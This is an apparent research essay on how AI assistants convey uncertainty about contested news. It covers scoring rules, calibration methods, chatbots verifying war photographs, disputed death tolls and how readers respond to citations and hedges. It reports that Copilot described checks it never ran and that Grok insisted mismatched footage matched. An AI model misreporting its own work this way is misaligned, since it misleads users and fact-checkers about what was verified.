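In 2025, Kalai and colleagues argued that models present guesses as fact because developers test them in a way that rewards guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point more on average than "I don't know". Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests therefore train them to guess.

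Their remedy is to tell the model how confident it must be to answer and to deduct points for errors. If the required confidence is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. Answering therefore raises the model's average score only when its confidence is above *t*. With *t* at 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering (0.6 − 0.4 × 3), while one that is 80% sure would gain 0.2.

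This rule teaches a model when not to answer, but it still treats every response as either a commitment or a refusal. The Brier score can reward levels of confidence between the two. If a model assigns a claim a 70% probability, it gets its best expected score by stating 70%, because any higher or lower figure gives a worse score on average. Some researchers already use the Brier score as a training reward.

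Neither rule works without an answer key. If a benchmark included a question about the cause of the Tarvask explosion a week after it happened, the best answer would be that the cause is unknown, but a grader looking for "gas leak" or "drone" would mark that answer wrong.

### Correcting the wording

One way to repair overconfident wording is to rewrite the answer after the model has produced it. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a system that does this in four steps:

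1. It estimates the model's confidence, for example by generating 20 answers and counting how many agree.
2. It corrects that estimate using earlier questions with known answers. If the model is right only 65% of the time when its answers suggest 90%, the system lowers 90% to about 65%.
3. It looks up five hedges that evaluators associate with roughly the corrected figure.
4. It gives the hedges to a language model, which rewrites the answer with suitable wording.

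When the researchers skipped the lookup and gave the rewriting model only the corrected figures, the wording matched the figures less closely. Across five open-weight models and three sets of questions, the full system reduced calibration error by up to 58%. A measure of how surprised a reader would be on learning the truth fell by up to 66%. Yeh and colleagues call this second measure faithfulness, but it depends on whether the answer is right, unlike the measure based on Yona and colleagues' work.

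The test used three small language models in place of human readers, so the improvement may be different for people. Step 2 is the bigger obstacle for contested events. A correction learned on one set of questions still helped on the other two, but all three sets contain questions with settled answers. Nobody has shown that a model's errors on exam questions predict its errors about an air strike that happened the same morning.

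Another approach changes the model itself. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to attach a confidence score to each sentence. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers, and training makes those that earn higher rewards more likely. Here, an answer earned a higher reward if its confidence scores matched how consistently the model gave the same information in its other answers. Correct answers also earned a smaller reward, which was one of the things that helped preserve accuracy.

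The new element was that the model also had to predict how well its confidence scores would match. Among answers with above-average faithfulness scores, training gave up to twice as much weight to those with accurate predictions. Afterwards, a separate language model turned the numbers into hedges suited to the text.

The researchers trained the models on 2,000 questions from one collection and tested them on ten. On a scale where 1 is perfect faithfulness, the results for two models with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, were:

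| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With the second judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even when prompted to pay attention to their own uncertainty. But the trained Llama answered only 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 69% for GPT-5. Liu and colleagues made the small models much better at expressing doubt, but GPT-5 is still the better choice for a user who wants the right answer.

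Both methods depend on a good estimate of the model's confidence. Companies that build on someone else's commercial model usually can't see its internal probabilities, so they have to prompt it to state its confidence or compare its repeated answers. Wang and Zhang tested 24 such methods on four models and found that none was best in every case, though methods that combined several signals did well under most conditions. They warn that a stated confidence may reflect a learned style of speaking more than the model's knowledge.

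### When nobody knows the answer yet

The questions in these studies come from science exams, medicine, mathematics and trivia, and nearly all have known answers. This makes scoring easy but leaves out the main difficulty of a contested event, which is that the sources disagree and some may be lying.

The earlier tests with conflicting documents come closer, but most measured whether a system declined to answer or wrongly gave a verdict. Shao and colleagues scored probabilities, but they told the models how reliable each report was. None of these tests shows how often claims that an assistant calls "likely" during a war later prove true.

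Researchers could find out by recording an assistant's statements now and scoring them once the facts emerge. For each claim, they would save the exact wording, the time, the pages the assistant had read and a rule for judging later whether it was true. For Tarvask, the rule might be that the claim of a drone strike counts as true if outside investigators report one after inspecting the depot. Sometimes the wait would be short. If an assistant had called Iran's technical-fault explanation for the January 2020 airliner crash "likely", researchers could have scored that claim within three days.

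Many disputes are never settled. Suppose an assistant calls 200 claims "likely", and a year later researchers can settle 50 of them and find that 30 are true. That is 60% of the settled claims, but the share of all 200 that are true could be anywhere from 15%, if every unsettled claim is false, to 90%, if every one is true. The settled claims probably aren't typical either, because investigators reach some places much sooner than others. Researchers should publish the number of unsettled claims next to the score.

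Claims about one event also tend to be right or wrong together. If 40 of the 50 settled claims rest on figures from the same ministry, the assistant's score could depend largely on whether a single report was accurate. A fair test would cover many unrelated events.

Testers should count attributed statements separately from the assistant's own estimates. "The government blames a gas leak" is true whatever started the fire. If testers marked it as a correct answer about the cause, an assistant could get a perfect score by quoting everyone and never giving an estimate. The test should record how often the assistant gave an estimate and how often its estimates were right.

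Until someone runs such a test, an assistant has little basis for attaching an exact percentage to a contested claim. Numbers are harder to misread than words, since nobody can read "70%" as 20%, but a figure like 73% suggests a calculation the assistant hasn't made. For most disputes, the assistant can use a plain term from a short list and give the evidence in the next sentence. It should give a number when it can name the source, such as a published forecast or an investigator's estimate.

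### Disputed numbers

Death tolls need the same care. In the invented earthquake from earlier, the health ministry counted 1,900 dead and the relief agency counted 2,600. An assistant tempted to average the two would report 2,250, a figure that neither source gave.

The average is also impossible if both counts are accurate. If the relief agency really recorded 2,600 different people, the total can't be lower than that. It could be higher, because the ministry's list may include people missing from the agency's, and it would be 4,500 if the lists didn't overlap at all.

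Comparing the names on the lists would narrow this down. If 1,700 people appear on both, the lists contain 1,900 + 2,600 − 1,700 = 2,800 different people. Statisticians can also estimate how many deaths both lists missed. The agency would then have found 1,700 of the ministry's 1,900 dead, or about 89%. If its 2,600 names are also 89% of all the dead, the total is about 2,900. This assumes that being on one list didn't affect a person's chance of being on the other, which is often untrue in a disaster or a war. An assistant shouldn't attempt the estimate from two press releases, but it should look for researchers who have compared the lists.

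Averaging makes sense when several people measure the same thing and are as likely to overestimate it as underestimate it, as when five surveyors measure a bridge. Parties to a war don't err that way. If an army says a strike killed 20 people and its enemy says 100, the average is 60, and the enemy can raise it to 110 by claiming 200. If the army says it hit an empty warehouse and doctors say 60 people died inside, the average of 30 fits neither account.

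A range is better than an average, but a bare range can mislead too. "Between 1,900 and 2,600 people died" suggests that the true figure lies between the two counts, when both may have missed people under the rubble. The assistant should say who stands behind each end and how they counted:

| Wording | Effect |
|---|---|
| About 2,250 people died. | Hides the dispute and gives a figure with no source |
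| Between 1,900 and 2,600 people died. | Shows a dispute but suggests that the truth must lie inside the range |
| Counts range from 1,900 (health ministry, hospital and morgue records) to 2,600 (relief agency, burials). Both may have missed people. | Shows who counted, how they counted and why the total could be higher |

The assistant can add its own judgement if the evidence supports it: "The ministry's figure is probably too low, because many families buried relatives without taking them to a hospital."

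A party shouldn't be able to widen the reported range just by announcing a number. If a rebel spokesman claims 20,000 dead and gives no names, places or method, "between 1,900 and 20,000" would give the claim the same standing as the two counts. The assistant can report the range from the two counts, then say that the rebels claim 20,000 and have published nothing to support it.

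## Checking photographs and videos

People ask AI assistants whether pictures from a war are real. Unlike death tolls, which are usually attributed to whoever did the counting, these pictures have often been copied from one post to another with no source named.

A genuine photograph of a bombed street can come from another country or an earlier war. To confirm that it shows the event in the caption, an assistant has to find the original and establish where and when it was taken. Any well-sourced report of a strike helps confirm that the strike happened, but it helps confirm that a picture shows that strike only if it contains the same picture or another view of the same scene.

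### Searching for a picture with words

Reverse image search tools, such as Google's and TinEye, turn a picture's colours, shapes and textures into a digital fingerprint and look for a match in their databases. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) reports that most of the seven chatbots the Tow Center tested in 2025 usually described the picture in words instead, searched for those words, and refined the search until they had an answer.

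AI assistants can misidentify a photograph because many pictures fit the same description. One ChatGPT model mistook a photograph of a house hit by the 2023 earthquake in Morocco for one from Ukraine, because both showed a kitchen with a partly collapsed ceiling. This weakness is serious in wars and disasters because ruined buildings and rows of graves look much alike in different countries.

Chatbots also misjudge which details matter. Given a photograph of the October 2024 floods in Valencia, Perplexity used a Spanish number plate, the style of the buildings and the muddy water to correctly identify the city, date and photographer. Grok picked up many of the same clues but gave too much weight to a T-shirt that read "Venice Beach", and answered that the photograph showed floods in Venice, Italy. Once a model got the place wrong, it often got the date and photographer wrong too.

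### How people trace an image

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli attacks on Iran, a missile hit a girls' primary school in the southern town of Minab. A video of a crowd outside a smoking, half-collapsed building soon spread. In New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026), an investigative journalist describes how to check such a video.

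The journalist took screenshots from several points in the video, searched for them on Google, Bing and Yandex, and found no copy from before 28 February. A source had said that the school stood next to a naval base on Resalat Boulevard, so the journalist followed that road on satellite images for about half an hour, looking for trees and a building that matched the video. Someone on Telegram then posted a match, which sped up the work. Two other researchers arrived at the same coordinates.

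These steps established where and roughly when someone filmed the video, but not who fired the missile. Investigators would need weapon fragments or footage of the impact to establish that. Some accounts offered a picture of a supposed misfired Iranian missile as proof, but it showed snow-capped mountains, which aren't visible from Minab. The picture came from Zanjan, about 800 miles away.

For a professional photograph, the agency's record can settle the place and date. In July 2025, Grok told X users that a picture of a girl begging for food in Gaza showed a Yazidi girl in Iraq in 2014. DW's *Grok gets it wrong on Gaza's malnourished kids* (2025) traced the picture to the Associated Press, whose records listed the photographer as Abdel Kareem Hana and the date as 26 July 2025. Another AP picture showed the girl from a different angle. Agency pictures are not always reliable, though. DW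 also reports that many photo agencies blocked a supplier called SalamPix or withdrew its pictures after learning that some had been manipulated with AI.

Assistants are most useful for working out where a photograph or video was taken. Bellingcat, which investigates using public material, found that several ChatGPT models did this better than Google Lens. Most of the chatbots in the Tow Center's test could read out-of-focus signs in a photograph of a Los Angeles protest. This helps when a picture is new and has no earlier copy online. Full Fact's *From London to Java* describes how AI helped fact-checkers trace a miscaptioned video to Temboro, in Indonesia. They then matched the street themselves using satellite images and Google Street View.

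Finding an earlier copy of a picture is harder for assistants. Of the models the Tow Center tested, only GPT-5 seemed to search with the picture itself, and only sometimes. The models identified the place most often, then the date, then the photographer.

### A real graveyard and a fake funeral

A few days after the Minab strike, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted an aerial photograph of freshly dug graves, which he said were for the schoolgirls. Gemini placed the photograph in Turkey and Grok placed it in Indonesia, and both linked it to unrelated disasters. *Incident 1493* (AI Incident Database, 2026), which draws on a Guardian report, records these errors and notes that researchers used satellite images to confirm that the photograph showed Minab. An Indian lawyer also said on X that the picture was from Indonesia during the Covid pandemic, and more than 600,000 people viewed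 the post.

*Mass burial of students in Iran* (2026), by the Indian fact-checking site Alt News, traces the picture's history. A reverse image search led to Araghchi's post. Reuters had published the same photograph on 2 March, crediting Iran's Foreign Media Department and the West Asia News Agency. The Iranian embassy in India had posted four more pictures of the site, and Alt News matched one of them to the Minab cemetery on Google Maps.

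The minister and the embassy both speak for the Iranian government, and Reuters credited a department of that government, so these sources give little independent support. The match with Google's map is much better evidence because Iran doesn't control the map. The match shows that the graves are in Minab, but not how many children are buried in them.

On 3 March another picture spread, showing mourners bending over rows of small shrouded bodies with portraits on them. The British MP Zarah Sultana was among those who shared it. The picture was AI-generated, and *Image Of Bodies Wrapped In White Fabric Does NOT Show Mass Funeral* (Malashenko, 2026) reports that the account that seems to have posted it first later wrote that it had used an AI image "symbolically to reflect the scale of the tragedy". Photographs of the funeral from established news organisations showed a different setting. A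 forensics expert told Full Fact that several shrouds had identical faces and that other portraits were featureless smears. Yet when Full Fact asked Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro about the picture, both identified it as real.

Grok and Gemini models rejected a genuine photograph of the burial site and accepted a fake one of the burial. The graves in the genuine photograph probably resembled graves elsewhere. The fake photograph showed a real event, so an assistant that searches for the event will find many reports of it.

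Grok made this second mistake in June 2025 with an AI-made video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv. It called the footage authentic and cited accurate CBS News, Newsweek and CNN reports of Iranian strikes. But a real strike gives people a reason to publish both genuine footage and fakes, so reports that the strike happened do little to show whether a particular video is genuine.

Grok also gave three different origins for the video of the Minab school. Chandra (2026), in *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?*, found that it told some users the video showed a 2014 attack in Peshawar, Pakistan, and others a 2021 attack in Kabul, before telling some it was from Minab. When a user asked for proof of the Peshawar answer, Grok linked to a 2014 NBC report. The footage in that report looked nothing like the video, but when the user pointed this out, Grok replied that the crowds, the smoke and a silver car "all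 match exactly".

### What the tests measured

The Tow Center gave the chatbots ten photographs by professional photojournalists and asked whether each was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it. Only 14 of 280 answers, or 5%, had the right place, date and photographer. GPT-5 did best, with just over a quarter right. That standard is strict, since most users care more about the place and date than the photographer's name. The models are also more than a year old, and a current assistant that can search with the image might do much better.

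More worryingly, every model called at least one of these genuine photographs AI-generated, and one ChatGPT model did so with six. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza partly because it "did not find this exact image in reputable news outlets", though Reuters had published it. ChatGPT later made the same mistake about the capture of Maduro. Some models also gave different verdicts on a downloaded photograph and a screenshot of it.

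From February 2026, Full Fact's reporters put a neutral question about each claim they were checking to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models, once just before publishing their article and again afterwards. Most of the material they tested was false. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Of the 33 errors before publication, 27 concerned a picture or video, and only one of those involved a model calling genuine footage AI-generated.

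Full Fact mostly asks about claims it is about to debunk, which gives models few chances to reject a real picture, so its results don't show that they rarely do. The Tow Center used only genuine photographs, so its test couldn't show whether models accept fakes. Full Fact also doesn't report how many questions it asked, so its count can't be read as an error rate.

Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models, and said that Gemini's website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retried them. By then Full Fact's articles were online, so the retest can't show what Gemini would have answered on the first day. OpenAI objected, more convincingly, that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image files. A model that receives only a link may never have examined the picture.

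Publishing a fact check often helped models identify fake pictures. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window corrected its answer afterwards. But two Gemini models still called a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission real, and Grok did the same with a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant.

The largest collection of answers comes from the earlier war between Israel and Iran. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) collected about 450,000 posts that Grok published between 12 and 15 June 2025, and used a language model to pick out nearly 130,000 about the conflict. Almost half of those dealt with misinformation and verification. The study didn't check all of them for accuracy, and its main error rate comes from answers about a single AI-made video of a wrecked airport in Tel Aviv.

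Users tagged Grok under that video 353 times and got 312 replies. Some replies posted within the same minute contradicted each other. X later attached a Community Note, a correction written by other users. Before the note appeared, 31% of Grok's replies said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and another 3% said it showed damage at a different airport. Grok began citing the note within about a minute and used it 67 times to say the video was fake, though a few replies still called it real.

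Most people ask before any such note exists. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about, on all sorts of subjects. No one had written a note for 84.4% of them. X was displaying notes on 968 of the posts, but only 55 of those notes were visible before the first question to Grok.

Professional fact-checkers sometimes work fast enough for assistants to use their findings early. Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service, began verifying footage from Minab within hours of the strike. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counted how often Grok's replies mentioned the service. The number rose from three on 27 February to 147 the next day, and had reached 560, in 17 languages, by the ceasefire on 8 April. The school strike was the most common subject. ASL19 was measuring the reach of its own fact-checkers, and it counted mentions rather than correct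 answers. The figures still show that an assistant can use a fact check almost immediately if it can access the page. In a survey that ASL19 cites, 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked AI crawlers and another 22.6% didn't know whether they did.

### The liar's dividend

As fake pictures become more convincing, it becomes easier to dismiss real ones. Someone facing genuine evidence of a crime can say that AI made it, and people who know how good the fakes are may believe the claim. Researchers named this advantage the "liar's dividend" in 2018.

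Some Iranian opposition accounts abroad called the photograph of the Minab graves AI-generated. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) argues that such accusations force victims to prove that their deaths and grief are real. It also describes Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced from northern Gaza who was raising money online for food. Users claimed he was AI-generated because the English embroidered on his blanket was garbled, as it often is on mass-produced textiles, and he spent hours defending himself against the claim.

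An assistant that wrongly calls a picture fake or old gives this kind of denial a seemingly neutral source. After Grok wrongly said the photograph of the girl in Gaza was taken in Iraq, many X users cited its answer to argue that hunger in Gaza was less severe than reported. The family of a child in such a picture can't correct every copy of the answer, and may not be online. During the 2026 war, for example, Iran's government cut internet connectivity to about 1% of its usual level.

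Wrongly accepting a fake also helps people who want to deny real events. In January 2026, Iranian security forces killed thousands of protesters. A commentator later posted an AI-made picture of blood-soaked streets in Tehran as evidence of the killings, and fact-checkers exposed it. Alimardani and Rigot argue that this helped the government cast doubt on the genuine evidence. Editing a real photograph can also do damage. *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic* (Alimardani, 2026) discusses AI-enhanced pictures of real prisoners that look manufactured, which makes the women's cases harder to defend.

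Some claims that a photograph is fake now come with what looks like scientific proof. After a strike on Tehran on 1 March 2026, an X user posted coloured "heatmaps" and answers from Gemini and ChatGPT as evidence that Erfan Kouchari's photographs of the victims were AI-generated. Two experts told anlen and Alimardani (*How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*, 2026) that the heatmaps didn't look like real forensic output. A second photographer, Hamid Vakili, had photographed the same scene seconds later from another position. Both worked for the same photo agency, so they weren't fully independent, but two matching views of one scene are still far better evidence than a heatmap from an unknown user.

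### Origin records and watermarks

Content credentials are records attached to an image file that can show which device or program produced the image, when, and what edits followed. A digital signature lets software detect later changes to the image or the record. AI image generators can also put a watermark in their output, sometimes as an invisible pattern that software can detect.

A watermark can show that AI produced an image. When the Iranian embassy in Austria posted a picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag, Google's SynthID detector showed that Google's AI had created it, according to EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines*. Content credentials can provide evidence that a picture came from a particular camera on a particular day. They can't show that the caption is true, because the scene may have been staged. A record of AI editing doesn't prove that a picture is fake, since photographers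 now use AI tools for ordinary adjustments.

A missing record is almost no evidence that a photograph is fake, because few photographs have a record and platforms often strip it on upload. Suppose 2% of the genuine war photographs on a platform still carry a record and none of the fakes do. A missing record is then 98% as likely for a genuine photograph as for a fake, so if the chance that a photograph is genuine was 50% before checking, finding no record lowers it only to 49.5%.

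A missing watermark doesn't show that a picture or video is genuine. Some generators don't add watermarks, and people who want to deceive can often remove them. OpenAI's video generator Sora marked all its videos, but Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) of NewsGuard found that the mark was easy to remove. When it was removed, Grok failed to identify Sora videos as AI-generated 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. An assistant's statement that it sees no signs of AI is therefore very weak evidence that a video is genuine.

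Satellite pictures need checking too. DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026) describes manipulated and AI-made aerial images that spread during the war. An assistant should compare a suspect picture with images of the same place from a mapping service or satellite company, rather than one posted with the claim.

### When an assistant can't trace an image

An assistant should say that a picture comes from an earlier event only if it has found a page from that time that contains the same picture, and it should link to that page. If Grok had followed this rule, it couldn't have placed the Minab video in Peshawar, because the NBC report contained different footage.

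An AI assistant should describe only the checks it has carried out. In the Tow Center's test, Copilot reported that it had extracted hidden data from a photograph of the Myanmar earthquake, but the file was a screenshot and contained no such data. Copilot also reported running three reverse image searches and consulting copyright records. It wrongly concluded that someone called John Smith had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow.

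If someone had asked about the graves before anyone had matched them to a map, an assistant could have written: "I can't confirm where this photograph was taken. Iran's foreign minister posted it and says it shows graves in Minab. I found no earlier copy, but I searched using a description, not the image itself, so that is very weak evidence that none exists. A reverse image search might find one, and you could compare the layout with satellite images of the town's cemetery."

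For the fake picture of the funeral, the answer should separate the event from the picture: "News organisations have published photographs of the funeral, but this picture isn't among the ones I found, and I can't trace it to a photographer. Several of the faces look identical, which suggests that AI made it." A reader who later learns that the picture is fake then has no reason to doubt that the funeral took place.

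Assistants can consistently tell users when they can't verify a claim. In June 2025 a post on X claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. Its author had posted the same thing earlier as an April Fool's joke. DFRLab examined more than 170 of Grok's replies about the post and found that Grok consistently said it couldn't verify the claim.

But the answer "I can't verify this" also suits anyone who wants a real atrocity to stay in doubt. The Tow Center found that models often hedged with words such as "likely" even when they correctly called a photograph real. An assistant should therefore stop hedging once good evidence appears. After Alt News had matched the graves to the cemetery, the right answer was that the photograph shows Minab, with a link to the comparison.

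## What readers take from citations and caveats

Links and hedges help only if readers notice and understand them. Researchers have tested this by showing people similar answers with and without links or warnings, and by recording how often people open the links.

### Links raise trust, even some bad ones

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. They randomly assigned participants to see no citations, one or five. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Most of the gain came with the first citation, and the difference between one and five was not statistically significant.

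Some participants got links taken at random from other people's questions. Relevant links raised trust by about 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13, after adjusting for age, politics and other characteristics. The researchers conclude that even random links raise trust, but they don't report whether the 0.13 points could be due to chance. Most readers couldn't have noticed the swap, because the links appeared as bare numbers and people had to hover over one to see its address. When participants checked a random link, they trusted the answer no more than one without links, but their trust in the chatbot's later answers didn't fall.

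A much larger experiment, Li and Aral's *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), found a smaller effect. The researchers showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI search on nine subjects, including gun control and inflation. Adding links raised trust by 0.09 points on a 7-point scale. In some answers they replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one, and trust didn't measurably change. Participants who opened only the other links would have found nothing wrong.

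Links significantly raised trust on only three of the nine subjects, and gun control and immigration were not among them. People with firm views may pay less attention to sources. If so, links would do little to persuade committed supporters of either side in a war.

Votes on competing answers show a similar pattern. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes from people who compared two anonymous answers to their own question. They used a language model to check whether the cited pages supported the text in about 800 conversations. In their statistical model of the votes, supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, with higher figures meaning a stronger link with winning. This is a correlation, and voters may have liked other qualities of the answers with irrelevant citations. But a developer who trained a model on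 such votes could end up rewarding it for adding irrelevant links.

The number of links is also a poor guide to accuracy. In the news test by Suzgun and colleagues, GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and Gemini 3 Pro in 84.7%, but Gemini got more questions right. Across all six models, the link between citing sources and accuracy was weak and not statistically significant, though six models are too few to rule out a relationship.

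### Few people open the links

The best evidence on whether readers click on sources comes from ordinary browsing. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked a source cited in an AI Overview on about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to those pages, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

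Pew Research Center counted only the first three cited links. It retrieved the overviews in April, so some may have differed from what people saw. The comparison also can't prove that overviews caused people to stop, although the differences remained after Pew accounted for the type of search and each person's habits.

People check citations more in experiments, but still not much. Ding and colleagues' participants hovered over a link in about 10% of the answers that had one. A quarter of those who saw one link per answer checked at least once during the experiment, compared with 58% of those who saw five. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants, which should have encouraged checking. The students checked ChatGPT's references most, hovering over about 22% of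 them and clicking about 12%. They were still mostly satisfied with the answers.

Some readers question the assistant instead of opening a source. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 489,283 exchanges with chatbots. When users replied to an answer that contained a checkable claim or recommendation, they asked for support or disputed it 28.7% of the time. Of these answers, 31.9% contained a phrase that invoked research, experts or another authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The true gap is probably smaller, because the saved records may have lost some links and about a third of the phrases in a small check were false matches.

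Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again usually produces a better response. But an assistant shouldn't rely on users to ask. If about one reader in a hundred opens a source, the other 99 see only the assistant's answer, so it is more important to name the source of a contested claim in the sentence itself.

### How readers respond to hedges

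Readers do react to expressions of doubt, sometimes very strongly. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people chose to rely on an answer after different opening phrases:

| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I would answer it's | 68% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

The figures in *Relying on the Unreliable* are all multiples of 4%, so each phrase may have received only about 25 judgements. Small differences between phrases could easily be chance, but the gap between 4% and 96% is far too large for that. Most people relied on "I would answer it's", even though the phrase doesn't claim certainty.

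*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim et al., 2024) tested whether hedges also help people reach the right answer. The study gave 404 people medical questions, and some of them also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. When those answers expressed doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but…", participants had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often, and their own answers were more accurate. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but…", had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The evidence is therefore stronger for first-person wording, but the study doesn't establish that it works better than impersonal wording.

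The gain in accuracy may depend on how many answers are possible. When there are only two, someone who rejects the wrong one is left with the right one. In a later experiment with four options, hedged answers didn't make people more accurate. News events often have more than two possible explanations. Someone who learns that an assistant is unsure whether a gas leak caused an explosion still doesn't know whether the cause was a drone, an artillery shell or an accident with a fuel truck.

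Readers are poor at telling which answers are wrong when the answers contain no hedge. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answers were correct, using only its explanations. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' estimates were higher for it only 59% to 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Participants also greatly overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions.

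Longer explanations increased people's confidence without helping them separate right answers from wrong ones. Participants ranked the right answer higher 54% of the time with long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, and 57% of the time with only a short statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". The difference is not meaningful. An assistant that adds lengthy background to a weak claim may therefore make the claim more convincing.

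Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matched its confidence by keeping only the responses in which the two agreed. People's estimates became better calibrated, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because they lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted. People asking about a closed city also lack that knowledge, so the assistant should also say what evidence would settle the question and who might publish it.

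One hedge per claim is enough, and adding more doesn't necessarily make an answer clearer. Duan and colleagues cite earlier research in which listeners averaged several probability words into one middling estimate. If an assistant writes that a drone strike is "very likely" and then adds "possibly" and "it may be", readers may be less confident than the evidence supports.

### Numbers and disagreements

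Readers seem to lose less trust in an uncertain number when it comes with a range than when it comes with a vague warning. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Some readers saw a figure alone, some saw it with a numerical range, and some with a verbal statement that it could be higher or lower. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the warning was verbal.

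These experiments used figures such as official statistics, where a range normally describes the margin of error around one estimate. A range of death tolls may instead combine the claims of two enemies. Nobody has shown that readers react the same way to "between 20 and 100 dead" when an army supplied the lower figure and its opponent the higher one.

Readers also respond differently to missing evidence and to disagreement between experts. *Conflict Aversion* (Smithson, 1999) found that people generally prefer sources that agree on a vague answer to sources that give precise but conflicting ones, even when both leave them equally uncertain. Gustafson and Rice (2020) reviewed experiments on science communication and found that reports of disagreement between experts tended to have negative effects on audiences, while error ranges and probabilities had neutral or positive ones. Readers may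 see disagreement as a sign that an expert is incompetent or biased, but see missing evidence only as a sign that more work is needed.

A design can easily blur the difference between claims that sources contradict and claims for which no source was found, as Li and Aral's experiment shows. One group saw Google's answers with some statements highlighted in orange, which meant that Google had found either content that probably differed from the statement or nothing relevant. Readers couldn't tell which. The highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on a 7-point scale, and people spent about five seconds less on each answer. The answers also had no links, so readers who wanted to investigate an orange statement had nothing to open.

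An assistant should say which kind of uncertainty it has found:

| State of the evidence in Tarvask | How the answer could put it |
|---|---|
| Nobody independent has examined the depot | The cause is unknown because no outside investigator has reached the depot. |
| Investigators have examined it and disagree | Two outside teams examined the wreckage. One identified drone parts, and the other thinks the parts came from a generator. |
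| Investigators agree and an interested party objects | Both outside teams identified drone parts. The government still blames a gas leak. |

"Experts disagree" would be accurate only in the second case. In the third, it would present the government's denial as a scientific dispute and make readers trust the investigators less.

### A caution in the sixth paragraph

In NPR's test, Meta AI wrongly credited *Le Point* with a story about Ukrainian soldiers supposedly staying in France illegally. Its answer included a useful caution that it had found no official French or Ukrainian confirmation, but the caution came too late. It first appeared in the sixth paragraph, under the heading "Context & caveats", and again at the end.

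Morgan Wack, the political persuasion researcher, told NPR that such a caveat is better than none, but doubted that it excuses the answer if a reader must first scroll through "seven things repeating disinformation". The caveat was also too weak, because it said that confirmation hadn't appeared "yet", which suggests that it might soon, and didn't correct the false attribution to *Le Point*.

Meta AI's answer should have opened with what the user most needed to know: "I found no evidence for this claim. It comes from a video that names *Le Point* as its source, but I can't find any such report by the magazine." The details of the story could have followed. Those two sentences would have given readers an accurate idea of the claim, which the first five paragraphs of the actual answer did not.

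When the evidence doesn't support a conclusion, an assistant should say so in its first sentence. "Nobody has established what caused the Tarvask explosion" is a better opening than the government's account, even if the rebels' account follows immediately. If one cause is much better supported, the assistant should open with that cause and the main evidence for it. If every answer opened with a general warning, readers would get the information later and learn to skip the first sentence.

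Some evidence suggests that corrections work better after a false claim than before it. Brashier and colleagues (2021), in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, labelled headlines as true or false before, during or after people read them. A week later, labels shown afterwards had cut mistakes by about 25%, and labels shown beforehand by about 6%. But everyone in that experiment saw the labels, while a chatbot user can stop reading at any point. An assistant could state the verdict first, so that people who stop early still see it, and repeat it briefly after describing a false story, which might help the others remember it.

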